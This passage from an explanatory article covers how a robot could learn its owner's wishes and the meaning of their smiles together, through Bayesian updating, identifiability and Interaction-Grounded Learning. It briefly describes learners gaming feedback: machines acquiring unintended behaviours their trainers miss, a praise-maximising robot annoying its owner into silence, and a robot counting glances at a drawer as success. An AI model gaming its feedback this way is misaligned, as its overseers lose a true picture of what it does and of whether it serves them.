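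A different theory would link facial expressions more directly to utility. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, set out the view that particular elements of an expression come directly from a person's appraisals, or evaluations of what is happening. An observer would infer these appraisals first and then the emotion. If this is right, a robot might be able to learn how its owner evaluates an event without inferring the emotion.

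The social view may also make it easier for the robot to learn what its owner wants. If people scowl to make someone stop, a scowl at the robot is about the robot's behaviour, and is better evidence of what the owner wants than a scowl that only shows a feeling. Gruber, Bazhydai and colleagues (2021), in *The ABC of Social Learning*, argue that humans and other animals learn what is valuable partly from others' emotional reactions, such as a parent's scowl or a partner's encouraging hug. They compare a young chimpanzee, which watches a dominant animal's reaction before crossing a dangerous road, to a child who looks to her siblings at a busy junction.

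Facial expressions and gestures can help a robot learn what its owner wants only if the owner thinks the robot is worth signalling to. An owner who thinks of it as an appliance, like a washing machine, may rarely scowl at it and may complain to their partner instead.

### Gestures and culture

A gesture can have several meanings within one culture and different meanings in others. The eyebrow flash, a rapid raising of the eyebrows, is a well-documented example. Barrett and colleagues review reports that people use it to greet each other, invite contact, express thanks and start flirting. In Samoa and several other places it can also mean "yes". Adults in Japan consider it an impolite greeting, while people in the United States and Europe use it to greet friends but not strangers. If the robot holds up a coat and its owner's eyebrows go up, the owner might be approving the coat or greeting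 someone at the door.

Nods are also ambiguous, because people nod to greet each other as well as to agree. Larger movements may be more informative. When students in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States posed expressions of emotion, the pattern they shared for fear included suddenly moving the whole body backwards in the chair. For pride, they sat up straight. But these were deliberate poses, and a person who is frightened or proud at home may not move in these ways.

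Posed faces suggest that cultures share some ideas about expression. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Paul Ekman studied the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, who lived far from Western cities. He asked Fore participants to show how their faces would look if they were the person in a short story, then showed videotapes of nine of them to 34 American students. The students chose from six emotion words, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. They recognised happiness in 73% of cases, sadness in 68%, anger in 51% and disgust in 46%, but surprise in only 27% and fear in only 18%.

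These results concern the faces people believe they make. Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured how people in small, remote cultures spontaneously move their faces during emotional events. They also report that people in such cultures do not always read faces as Western theories predict. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea, for example, interpreted the wide-eyed, gasping face that those theories associate with fear as a sign of anger and a threat. A robot that took this face for fear might come closer to reassure someone who wanted it to back off.

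Cultures also differ in how much people smile. The British Academy's *When did humans start to smile?* describes an analysis by Jeffrey Girard and Daniel McDuff of more than 850,000 people in 31 countries watching television advertisements. People smiled more in individualistic countries and in countries with low population density. The best predictor of smiling was how diverse a country's immigration had been over its history. One explanation is that people who shared neither a language nor social norms had to rely more on facial expressions.

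How often someone smiles limits how much a smile can reveal. If an owner smiles after 70% of bad outcomes, the likelihood ratio is at most about 1.4, even if they smile after every good one. If another owner smiles after 5% of bad outcomes and 20% of good ones, the ratio is 4, so the robot would learn more from this owner's smile. Calvo, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues (2014), in *Recognition of Facial Expressions of Emotion is Related to their Frequency*, had 30 observers record the expressions they saw in daily life. Happy faces made up 31% of the 2,462 observations, more than any other basic expression. A robot will therefore see plenty of smiles, but it needs to know how often its owner smiles even when nothing good has happened.

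### Praise, blame and silence

Even when people deliberately train a machine, they do not use praise only to report that something went well. In *Social is special*, Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) ask whether a learner should treat praise as a reward to collect or as information about the value of an action. A reward is part of an experience, like the taste of honey. The value of an action depends on the future rewards it leads to, so opening a honey jar has value before anyone tastes the honey.

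One example is a toddler, Maria, who is trying to open a box but can't quite do it. Her mother smiles, encourages her and then has to leave. If Maria wanted only smiles, she would have no reason to continue once they stopped. But she takes the encouragement to mean that she is on the right track, carries on, and opens the box. The smile came after a failed attempt, so it was good evidence that Maria should keep going but not that she had succeeded. A robot struggling to fit the last book onto a shelf should interpret its owner's smile in the same way.

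Ho and colleagues note that machines designed to maximise people's rewards have had disappointing results. These machines often unlearn their early training or acquire behaviours that their trainers did not intend and fail to notice.

Cederborg describes an alternative called Policy Shaping, which treats praise or blame as a comment on the action the learner chose in a particular situation, and makes that action more or less likely there. The difference matters most when the owner mainly criticises. A robot that maximised praise minus blame would then have a reason to become so annoying that the owner stopped interacting with it, whereas a Policy Shaping robot would not, because the criticism would be useful information about what not to do.

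People who encourage a failing learner and give more praise than blame make their praise weaker evidence. Suppose a trainer gives feedback as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Feedback | After a good action | After a bad action | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "good" from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 60% | 30% | 2 | 67% |
| Blame | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 14% |
| Silence | 35% | 40% | 0.88 | 47% |

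One instance of blame from this trainer is stronger evidence than one instance of praise, and silence reveals almost nothing.

Another trainer's silence might reveal a lot. Cederborg imagines one who stops giving feedback once the learner has finished learning, so silence would mean that all is well. A trainer who has given up would also fall silent, but for the opposite reason. Ho and colleagues describe a student, Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing in short, clear sentences. After Allen graduates, the mentor stops reading his work, so the praise ends however good his sentences are. A robot therefore has to detect whether the owner is still watching before it draws any conclusion from silence.

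In experiments with buttons, people encouraged a failing robot and praised a repair more than they blamed the damage. These findings may not apply to faces. Encouragement seems likely to carry over, since people smile at struggling toddlers, but the Maria example is an illustration, not an experiment. The balance of praise and blame is harder to predict, because someone might feel too kind to press "bad" and still frown without noticing.

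A person who presses no button has given no signal, but a face on camera always has some expression, so the robot has to decide whether a blank one counts as a reaction. A button press is also deliberate and meant for the robot. Ho and colleagues include smiles and scowls in their theory, but only when someone uses them to change another's behaviour. An owner who winces when the robot drops a cup may not be trying to change what it does, so the robot cannot assume that the wince follows the same rules as blame.

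## Inferring a person's wishes and the meaning of their reactions together

A robot new to a home doesn't know what its owner wants or how the owner's wishes affect their face. If it knew the owner's wishes, it could learn what their smiles mean by watching them react to good and bad results. It could also work in the other direction, using smiles it already understood to find out what the owner wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer (2014), in *A social learning formalism*, treat this as one inference problem with two unknowns, where progress on either helps with the other. They define the problem and sketch algorithms for it, but do not report any experiment with faces.

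### The parts of the formalism

The world is in a state s, and the learner takes an action a. Cederborg and Oudeyer call the state and action together a situation. The person responds with a reaction f, such as a smile, a nod or a button press. The learner keeps a history h of all situations and reactions so far.

The learner never sees the values of the utility function u*. The reaction model, Ω, connects these values to the reactions that the learner does see. For each situation, history and utility function, it gives the probability of every possible reaction:

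P(f | s, a, h, u*)

The history matters because people's reactions depend on what came before, as when they encourage a robot that has failed a lot.

A reaction model can be quite simple. Cederborg and Oudeyer mention one by Loftin and colleagues that describes a trainer with three numbers: how often the trainer misjudges an action, how often they praise an action they think is correct, and how often they criticise one they think is incorrect. If these are 10%, 60% and 40%, the trainer praises a correct action 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of the time, criticises it 0.1 × 0.4 = 4% of the time, and otherwise stays silent.

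### When the robot knows how its owner reacts

Cederborg and Oudeyer begin with an unrealistically easy version of the problem, in which the learner and the person both see the whole world. The learner also knows Ω and how probable each utility function is before it sees any reactions.

Take an invented example. The owner wants a cup on either the left shelf or the right shelf, and the robot considers the two equally likely. It knows that this owner smiles after 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. It puts the cup on the left shelf, and the owner smiles. Written with probabilities instead of odds, the update for each utility function u that the robot considers possible is

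new P(u) = old P(u) × P(f | s, a, h, u) / P(f)

where P(f) is the probability that the robot gave to a smile before it saw one, averaged over the possible utility functions. Here that is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The probability that the owner wants the cup on the left therefore rises to 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 80%. A second smile, if it is independent of the first, raises it to 94%.

The fraction in the update measures how well a hypothesis predicted the reaction compared with the other hypotheses. The update works for any reaction with a known probability, including demonstrations from a person who is perfect 80% of the time and random otherwise.

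### When the meaning of a smile is also unknown

In the next version, the robot doesn't know Ω and has several guesses about it, which Cederborg and Oudeyer call interpretation hypotheses. Suppose it has two. On the plain reading, the owner smiles after 80% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. On the reversed reading, these percentages are swapped.

A smile no longer has a fixed meaning, so the robot has to assess its guesses in pairs, each consisting of one utility function u and one interpretation Ω:

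P(u, Ω | f) ∝ P(u) × P(Ω) × P(f | s, a, h, u, Ω)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The robot works out the product on the right for every pair, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 100%. To find the probability of a particular utility function or interpretation, it adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that contain it.

If the robot starts with even odds on the shelves and on the readings, a smile after it puts the cup on the left has this effect:

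| Shelf the owner wants | Reading of smiles | Before | Chance of a smile | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Plain | 25% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| Left | Reversed | 25% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Right | Plain | 25% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Right | Reversed | 25% | 80% | 20% | 40% |

The two rows for the left shelf add up to 50%, so the robot has learned nothing about the shelf from the smile. The rows for the plain reading also add up to 50%. Trying the other shelf doesn't help, because a straight face when the cup goes on the right fits the first and last rows equally well.

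The robot does better if it has some reason to favour the plain reading. Suppose it initially gives that reading a probability of 90%, because most people smile at what they like. The "before" column then becomes 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%, and a smile after "left" raises the probability of the left shelf to 74%. A second smile raises it to 85% and a third to 89%, but further smiles can never raise it above 90%.

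This ceiling exists because two of the pairs, "left, plain" and "right, reversed", give the same probability to every reaction the owner could have to either shelf. The robot started with "left, plain" as nine times as likely, and seeing more reactions to the shelves can't change that ratio. Cederborg and Oudeyer note that when pairs make identical predictions, the best a learner can do is to average their utility functions, weighted by their prior probabilities.

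A 90% ceiling may be good enough for a cup. If the right choice has a utility of 1 and the wrong one −1, the expected utility of the left shelf is just under 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 when the probability is near the ceiling, and the robot should go ahead. For a vase that could fall off the wrong shelf, a mistake might have a utility of −12. The expected utility would then be about 0.9 − 1.2 = −0.3, and the robot should leave the vase where it is.

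Other kinds of doubt about smiles do less harm than the reversed reading, which limits what the robot can learn. Suppose the 10% alternative were instead an owner who smiles half the time whatever the robot does. One smile would then raise the probability of the left shelf to 77%. Random smiles would slow the robot's learning, but further smiles could still bring that probability arbitrarily close to 100%.

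### Learning from an anchor

The robot can get round this limit if it already knows that some other action is good. Suppose that it has even odds on the two readings and knows that dirty cups go in the dishwasher. It puts one there, and the owner smiles. The plain reading gave this smile a probability of 80% and the reversed reading gave it 20%, so the plain reading rises from 50% to 80%. If the robot then puts the clean cup on the left shelf and the owner smiles again, the left shelf rises to

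0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

After two smiles at the dishwasher, the plain reading would have a probability of 94%, and one smile after "left" would raise the shelf's probability to 76%. After three smiles at the dishwasher, these figures would be 98% and 79%. The shelf's probability approaches 80%, the figure that a robot certain of the plain reading would reach from one smile after "left".

The robot also gets to 68% if the smile at the shelf comes before the smile at the dishwasher, as long as it has kept track of the pairs. As the table shows, the smile at the shelf leaves the totals for the shelves and for the readings at 50%, but it raises the combined probability of "left, plain" and "right, reversed" from 50% to 80%. The robot has learned how the owner's wish and the meaning of the smile are related. If it stored only the totals, it would lose this information, and the smile at the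 dishwasher would leave the shelf at 50%. A robot that can't store every pair can keep its old records and reinterpret them later, as Cederborg and Oudeyer also suggest.

Their main example of an anchor is the simple task that a learner masters from many demonstrations, some of which fail. The learner estimates how good each recorded attempt was, then adjusts the software that processes the person's face to predict those estimates as well as possible. In a harder task, the learner uses this software to detect and ignore demonstrations that probably failed.

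The failure detector can help even if it is fairly inaccurate. Suppose 40 of 100 demonstrations fail, and the detector throws out half of the failures and a tenth of the successes. The learner keeps 54 successes and 20 failures, so the share of failures falls from 40% to 27%.

A known task can also help a learner choose between two programs for reading faces. One might miss anger and boredom, while the other misses disappointment and fear. They could be equally accurate overall, but a robot that needs to recognise failure should choose the one whose output is more useful for detecting it. Cederborg and Oudeyer would ignore even an accurate model of a person's emotions if it didn't help the learner find out what to do.

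A learner can also use anchors to detect when a person's judgement is unreliable. In another of their examples, 90% of a person's evaluations are correct, and the other 10% are wrong because something blocks the person's view. The learner can master the task despite the errors. It can then identify the wrong evaluations and search its camera images for what those cases have in common. Once it can recognise a blocked view, it can give less weight to evaluations the person makes without seeing properly.

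A learner can recognize encouragement in a similar way. When it fails at a task whose goal it knows and is praised anyway, it notes the tone of voice. It then checks whether the same tone accompanies praise for failure in an unrelated setting, and estimates how often this happens. When it hears the tone in a new task, it can treat the praise as probable encouragement.

Each of these methods depends on reactions carrying over from one task to another. If the robot were certain of the plain reading for dishwashers but thought there was a 10% chance that the same owner's smiles were reversed for shelves, the 90% ceiling would apply again. A complete reversal seems unlikely. It seems more likely that the owner smiles less often at shelves, or smiles politely because the task is hard. Either would slow the robot's learning but usually not stop it. Cederborg and Oudeyer have the learner test its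 reading of expressions on a new task before relying on them.

### When there are too many pairs

The cup example has only four pairs, so the robot can calculate everything exactly. With 10,000 utility functions and 1,000 interpretations, it would have ten million pairs. If either can vary continuously, the sums become integrals that may be impossible to compute in practice.

Cederborg and Oudeyer sketch several approximations. The crudest compares a person's first interactions with typical records for a few types of people, and permanently adopts the closest type's interpretation. Another gives a point to whichever interpretation best predicted the latest reaction, and uses the one with the most points to update the estimate of utility. A better one keeps a limited set of utility functions and a limited set of interpretations, and replaces those that predict new reactions badly. Between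 replacements, it alternately improves the interpretations, treating its current estimate of utility as correct, and improves the estimate of utility, treating the interpretations as correct. They borrow this alternation from expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for estimating two unknowns that depend on each other. They also extend the approach to people who react in several different ways.

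Alternating can reinforce an initial mistake. In the cup example, suppose the robot starts by assuming the reversed reading. It sees smiles at the left shelf and concludes that the owner wants the cup on the right. When it checks its interpretation against this conclusion, the reversed reading fits the smiles well, so the robot becomes more confident in both mistakes. Seeing more smiles won't correct them, but an anchor might.

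### Choosing actions that settle the question

So far the robot has only analysed a fixed record. In their third version of the problem, Cederborg and Oudeyer let the robot choose actions to gain information.

Suppose an owner rates each of the robot's actions with a number. The robot doesn't know whether the number is the utility of its latest action, or that utility minus the average utility of its previous six actions. It has just done six things worth 0, and now does something worth 6. Both hypotheses predict a rating of 6, so the rating doesn't distinguish them. But if the robot keeps repeating the action, an owner who rates each action by itself will give 6 every time, while an owner who compares it with the previous six will give 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and then 0.

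Boredom could produce a similar decline. Cederborg and Oudeyer recognise that people may stop giving feedback, or pay less attention, when a learner repeats itself. The robot therefore has to consider both what it will learn immediately from an action and how the action will affect the owner's later reactions.

To choose the most informative action exactly, the robot would have to consider every pair of hypotheses, every reaction possible under each pair, and how much each reaction would improve its policy. This is usually too much to compute, and the obvious shortcuts can lead the robot to seek information that doesn't help it act. A robot that sought out surprises might spend its time watching television static, because static is completely unpredictable. A robot that tried to learn as much as possible about u* might work hard to distinguish between two utility functions that recommend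 the same actions.

### When the owner or the robot sees only part of the world

An owner who is reading a book may not notice where the cup goes. The fourth version's reaction model therefore uses w, the person's belief about the state of the world, instead of the real state. The robot has to estimate w from its information about the room and its camera images of the person, which may show where the person is looking.

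Suppose the robot is certain of the plain reading but thinks there is only a 50% chance that the owner saw the cup. Suppose also that an owner who missed it would smile half the time for other reasons. An owner who wants the cup on the left then smiles with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%, and one who wants it on the right smiles with probability 35%. A smile therefore raises the probability that the owner wants the left shelf to only 65%, compared with 80% when the owner is certainly watching. The robot would learn more by waiting until the owner looked up.

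In the fifth version, the robot no longer has a perfect view and works from sensor readings. The mathematics hardly changes, but the robot now has many more ways to explain a puzzling reaction. If the owner smiles at an action one day and frowns at seemingly the same action the next, the robot may have misread a face, or the two actions may have differed in a way it failed to detect.

Cederborg and Oudeyer use the simpler versions partly to stop researchers from relying on such explanations. If the learner sees everything perfectly and still gets inconsistent reactions, the cause must lie with the person. The person might have missed a relevant object, or seen the whole action once and only its result the next time. They might also be rewarding progress or encouraging a robot that has failed a lot.

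### Where the starting probabilities come from

The robot needed some basis for giving 90% to the plain reading. In the sixth version, nobody tells the learner how common each reaction model is, but a learner that has worked with several people could estimate this while it learns about each of them. If a robot had served twenty owners and found that nineteen smiled mostly at good results, it could start with the twenty-first at a little over 90% on the plain reading. It would have needed anchors or other evidence to interpret those earlier owners' reactions, because records that fit both readings for every owner would not show which reading is more common.

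The seventh version has a real person in an ordinary environment, and success depends on the person's informed preferences. Cederborg and Oudeyer propose treating existing learning algorithms as interpretation hypotheses, because each makes an assumption about people that observations can test. One algorithm might assume that a person evaluates results, while another assumes that they evaluate how close the learner's behaviour is to good behaviour. Suppose a robot carries a cup to the correct shelf but lets go slightly too early, and the cup breaks. An owner who evaluates results should frown, but one who evaluates how close the behaviour was to good behaviour might smile. If the robot already knows the task, it can search its records for cases like this and keep the algorithm that better predicted the reactions.

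Cederborg later warned that every interpretation a machine can represent will be wrong, because people are too complex to model exactly. The Bayesian update compares only the hypotheses the robot has, so it can make the robot very sure of the least bad one. Suppose the owner smiles because of a comedy on the television next to the left shelf. A robot that is certain of the plain reading and treats ten smiles as independent would raise its probability for the left shelf from 50% to more than 99.999%. If it considered that something else might be causing the smiles, it would be much more cautious.

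Cederborg adapts a thought experiment to show how a learner might avoid overconfidence. Someone writes down a set of values and seals it in an envelope. An agent tries to act on these values but can't open the envelope, so it must rely on rough guesses about what a person would be likely to write. It might still act fairly reasonably without ever becoming certain about the contents. This approach is appealing for a robot, but Cederborg does not turn it into an update rule.

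### Tests with words and brain signals

Researchers have tested the central idea with signals other than faces. *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* (Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer, 2011) describes a system that estimates a task and the way a teacher gives feedback at the same time. The system starts with some words whose meaning it knows and uses them to learn what new ones mean. In computational tests, it could learn the task from noisy feedback. Cederborg's thesis, *A Formal Approach to Social Learning*, includes an experiment in which a learner estimates both a task and the meaning of a teacher's evaluative comments.

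In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues removed the known words and used brain signals recorded with electrodes on the scalp. These signals differ depending on whether a person thinks a machine has just made a correct or an incorrect move. Earlier systems could tell the two apart with about 80% accuracy, but only after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration to collect labelled examples from each user.

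Grizou and colleagues have the machine consider every task the user might have in mind. In their main simulation, an agent moves around a grid of 25 squares, and the user wants it to reach one of them. For each possible target, the algorithm labels the user's signal after each move as "correct" or "incorrect", depending on whether the move was a good one for that target. It then leaves out one signal at a time, trains a classifier on the others, and checks how well the classifier predicts the missing signal's label. The predictions are better for the right target than for a wrong one, because similar signals then tend to get the same label.

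Once one target is far enough ahead of all the others, the agent goes there, and the user can start on a new task. The machine started without an anchor, but the solved task now serves as one, so the machine can label all the earlier signals and learn the next task faster.

The machine can do this because some of its moves would get the same feedback whichever task is correct. Grizou and colleagues illustrate this with a T-shaped maze, where the user wants the agent to reach either the left or the right end of the top bar. If the agent only moves along the bar, two opposite interpretations of the signals fit equally well, as they did for the robot with the two shelves. If it only moves up and down the stem, it learns what the signals mean, because going up is correct for both goals, but it doesn't learn which goal the user has. An agent that does both can work out the goal. The machine therefore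 has to account for its uncertainty about both the signals and the goal when it plans its moves. In their tests on simulated and recorded brain signals, this was necessary to solve the task efficiently.

Their algorithm assumes that the correct task is on the machine's list of tasks, that the user and the machine both know a finite list of meanings the signals can have, and that the relation between signals and meanings stays fixed. The only meanings used in this work are "correct" and "incorrect", but they could also include instructions such as "go left". A household robot could satisfy the first assumption if the task were to put a cup on one of two shelves. The other two are much harder to satisfy when the signals are an owner's facial expressions, because nobody has a complete list of what a smile can mean, and its meaning can change when a guest walks in.

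## Assumptions that make the meaning of a reaction recoverable

The two opposite readings that left the robot unable to choose a shelf exist for every task and every kind of reaction. Take any utility function u and any reaction model Ω. Replace u with −u, so that the person now dislikes everything they liked. Then replace Ω with a reversed model Ω′, which gives a person with utility −u the same reactions that Ω gives a person with utility u:

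P(f | s, a, h, −u, Ω′) = P(f | s, a, h, u, Ω)

The original pair and the reversed pair give the same probability to every reaction in every situation, so neither a longer record nor a cleverer choice of actions can help distinguish them.

Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) make the same point about a hidden reward that is either 0 or 1 in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*. For any environment, they construct another that swaps the 0s and 1s and also swaps the reactions to them. A learner would see identical feedback in both environments, even though an action that earns 1 in the first earns 0 in the second.

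They also describe an even less useful kind of feedback, in which the owner responds to everything the robot does by describing it, as in "you put the cup on the left shelf". The robot already has this information, and the description gives no evidence of whether the owner wanted the cup there.

A quantity is identifiable if a learner could recover it from unlimited data under stated assumptions. Without assumptions, a person's utility is not identifiable from their reactions. The learner can rule out the reversed pair (−u, Ω′) by assuming either that nobody would have the preferences −u represents or that nobody reacts the way Ω′ describes.

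### Preferences and irrationality

Researchers who try to infer preferences from choices have the same problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who can already predict everything a person will do. The observer wants to split this behaviour into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, the rule that turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes.

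If the planner can be anything, every reward function fits every behaviour. Someone who drinks tea each morning may love tea and be good at getting what they want, may hate tea and reliably do the opposite of what would satisfy them, or may want nothing at all and make tea out of habit. Watching them for longer won't show which is true, because all three explanations predict the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that picking the simplest explanation doesn't solve the observer's problem. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program can reverse an explanation by putting a minus sign in front of the reward function and another in the planner, so an explanation and its reverse are about equally simple.

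Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest. If we assume the tea drinker wants nothing, the program only has to reproduce what they do. A realistic explanation must also specify which of their choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of these people would have to include the size of that effect for each kind of goods.

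An explanation and its reverse are equally simple in any programming language that can express operations like negation briefly, which seems a mild condition. The claim that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with only qualitative arguments and call it a conjecture.

An observer who then tries to help the person can lose a lot by getting the reward function wrong. Suppose a helper must pick one of two drinks, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1. Picking the wrong drink loses 2 relative to the right one, and tossing a coin loses 1 on average. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, in general, a helper who knows nothing about the reward function can't guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible loss.

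Most of this carries over to reactions, with the reaction model in place of the planner. With no restrictions on the reaction model, any utility function fits any record of smiles. In one such model, the owner has no wishes and simply smiles whenever books go on shelves. Explanations of smiles are also as easy to reverse as explanations of choices.

Choices have one advantage over faces, which is that people choose in order to get something, so it is natural to assume that they usually pick what they prefer. A frown need not be an attempt to get anything, and someone who frowns with pleasure is unusual but not mistaken. A robot could use the assumption about choices by watching its owner choose between tea and coffee and noting their face when they get the one they chose. This would show whether the owner smiles at things they like or dislike. However, the robot's interpretation would also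 be subject to people's errors of choice, such as those of the participants who chose the longer cold-water trial.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. These assumptions encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and an observer can't deduce them from observations alone.

### Interaction-Grounded Learning

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* gives assumptions under which a learner can provably recover a hidden reward from feedback. Suppose the household robot has to put objects away in ten places, and each object belongs in exactly one of them. In each round, the robot sees a context x, such as a camera image of the object, and takes an action a, its choice of place. The hidden reward r is 1 if the place is right and 0 if it is wrong. The robot never sees r, but it sees a feedback vector y, a list of numbers describing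 the owner's face.

The theory makes three assumptions. First, the feedback must carry some information about the reward. Second, for a given reward, the feedback must not depend on the context or the action, so the owner must react the same way to a misplaced book as to a misplaced coat. Third, some policy that the learner can follow, such as acting at random, must earn a low enough reward.

The robot searches for two things at once. One is a policy π, which picks a place for each object. The other is a reward decoder ψ, which turns a face into a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the reward. The robot can't simply look for the pair with the highest average decoded reward, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every face would give every policy a perfect score. The robot therefore subtracts the score that the same decoder gives to a bad policy:

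L(π, ψ) = V(π, ψ) − V(π_bad, ψ)

Here V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward when the robot follows π, and π_bad is the bad policy. A decoder that outputs 1 for every face now scores 0.

Let V(π) be the true average reward, which the robot can't see. Let m₁ be the decoder's average output after a success and m₀ its average output after a failure. Since the face depends only on the reward, these averages are the same for every policy, and

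V(π, ψ) = V(π) × m₁ + (1 − V(π)) × m₀

Subtracting the same expression for the bad policy leaves

L(π, ψ) = (V(π) − V(π_bad)) × (m₁ − m₀)

The robot can estimate the left side from its records even though it can't see the quantities on the right. If the decoder is better than useless, so that m₁ is larger than m₀, a policy with a higher true reward gets a higher score.

The owner from earlier smiles after 50% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones, so a decoder that outputs 1 for a smile and 0 otherwise has m₁ − m₀ = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Random placement is right 10% of the time, so a policy that is always right scores (1 − 0.1) × 0.2 = 0.18.

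The reversed reading also gets a positive score because both factors are negative. A decoder that outputs 1 for a straight face has m₁ − m₀ = −0.2. A policy that always chooses a wrong place has V(π) − V(π_bad) = −0.1, so together they score 0.02. The robot picks the right pair, which scores 0.18.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* turns this comparison into a formal condition. The best policy π* and the best decoder ψ* must satisfy

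(V(π*) − V(π_bad)) × (m₁* − m₀*) ≥ V(π_bad) + η

where η is some positive margin. A reversed pair can never score more than V(π_bad), because no policy earns less than 0 and no decoder's gap is below −1. The condition therefore ensures that the right pair wins. In the example, 0.18 exceeds 0.10, so η can be as large as 0.08. With only two places, random placement is right half the time, and the condition fails even for a perfect decoder. That is why the robot with two shelves was stuck.

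The main theorem adds what happens with a limited number of records. Let ε be the statistical error in the scores, which shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of records. If ε is at most η/2, then with high probability the policy that the robot learns falls short of the best one by at most

2ε / (m₁* − m₀*)

Weak reactions make this worse. With a gap of 0.2, the bound is five times as large as it would be with a perfect decoder. If ε is above η/2, the theorem gives no guarantee, and the robot might settle on the reversed reading.

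The paper also gives an algorithm, E2G, for learning while acting. It starts with random actions and later alternates between exploring and using what it has learned. With K actions and a margin of η, the analysis requires at least about 2K²/η² initial random actions. For ten places and a margin of 0.08, that means putting away 31,250 objects at random, about nine in ten of them in the wrong place. Such guarantees usually overstate the number needed, but few owners would tolerate even a small fraction of that many misplaced objects.

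### Guessing digits from pictures

The experiments in *Interaction-Grounded Learning* involved no people. The learner saw an image of a handwritten digit and guessed the digit. It then saw an image of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right or a handwritten 0 if it was wrong, but it was not told which of these meant success.

The learner that had to infer rewards from feedback images identified about 82% of digits correctly after training on 60,000 random guesses. A learner that saw the true reward for each guess reached about 86%, and one that saw the right answer for each image reached about 91%. Hiding the reward therefore lowered accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, but the test was easy because each feedback image showed the reward far more clearly than a smile would.

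Sorting the feedback images into two groups and then working out which group is good could also solve this task, but the paper proves that this can't work in general. The task could have ten versions. In the first, a right guess produces an image of a 0, and a wrong guess produces an image of a random other digit. In the second, a right guess produces a 1, and so on. Since random guesses are right 10% of the time, each digit makes up 10% of the feedback in all ten versions. A method that looks only at the feedback images can't tell the versions apart, so it must fail on at least one.

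The joint search can tell them apart because it also uses the context and action that came before each image. A robot likewise has to keep track of what it was doing when it saw each reaction, because sorting a week of images of its owner's face into groups wouldn't show which group is the good one.

### When the reaction depends on the action

Faces probably violate the independence assumption. An owner is likely to look at the place where the robot has just put something, whether or not it is the right place. Suppose the robot always uses the top drawer, and its decoder outputs 1 when the owner is looking at the top drawer. This policy and decoder together score 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, far more than the 0.18 for the right policy with the smile decoder. The robot would put everything in the top drawer and count each glance as a success.

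*Interaction-Grounded Learning* acknowledges that independence is its most restrictive assumption. It suggests removing the influence of the context and action from the signal before learning begins, as brain-signal researchers often do. Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, instead build the assumption into the search for a decoder. Their method uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It favours decoders for which the feedback reveals little more about the context and action once the decoded reward is known. They report better results than the existing method in several settings, but no decoder can make the assumption true if the owner's gaze follows the robot's arm.

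Xie and colleagues weaken the assumption by letting the feedback depend on the action as well as the reward, but not on the context once both are fixed. For example, the owner may look at the top drawer whenever the robot uses it, as long as their reaction doesn't also depend on which object went in.

The method handles each action separately. For the top drawer, the robot searches for a rule that predicts from an object whether it belongs there, and a decoder that estimates from the owner's face whether it did. The two should agree when the object and the face come from the same occasion, and disagree when the robot shuffles its records and pairs an object from one occasion with a face from another. If agreement were the only requirement, both could meet it by always outputting 0.

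This works because, across the times the robot used the top drawer, only the reward connects the object with the face. If the prediction and the decoder agree, the reward must therefore be the reason. The glance at the drawer doesn't help them agree, because it happens every time.

The robot still can't tell which of the two groups of faces is good. Xie and colleagues resolve this by requiring the designer to know whether each action is usually right or usually wrong under some baseline policy, such as acting at random. For example, a random object belongs in the top drawer less than half the time, so if the decoder classifies most random objects as belonging there, the robot reverses the decoder's output.

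The proof combines the weaker independence assumption with a stronger assumption about the signal, which is that some decoder can identify the reward perfectly from the feedback and the action. The owner who smiles after 50% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones doesn't meet this requirement if smiles are the only feedback the robot gets.

Xie and colleagues tested the new method on 271 classification datasets, with feedback that consisted of the learner's own answer and whether it was right. The original method averaged 16% accuracy, below the 25% from always giving the same answer. The new method averaged 36%, compared with 58% for a learner given the true reward. On a subset of 83 large datasets, the new method reached 50%, compared with 58% for the learner given the true reward.

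They also simulated a brain-scanning experiment. A person imagines the number 7, 8 or 9, and the learner guesses the number from activity in part of the brain. The person then sees the guess and judges whether it matches, so the resulting brain signal mixes the sight of the number with the judgement. The original method stayed at about 33% accuracy, which is chance. The new one identified 89% of the numbers with 1% noise in the signals, and 64% with 10% noise. The simulator drew on real scans, but nobody took part in the guessing game.

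### When the reaction depends on the person

Some people smile when they are pleased, while others only stop complaining. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) allows the meaning of feedback to vary with the context, which can include who is giving it. The paper also extends the theory to tasks with several steps, in which the person reacts only at the end.

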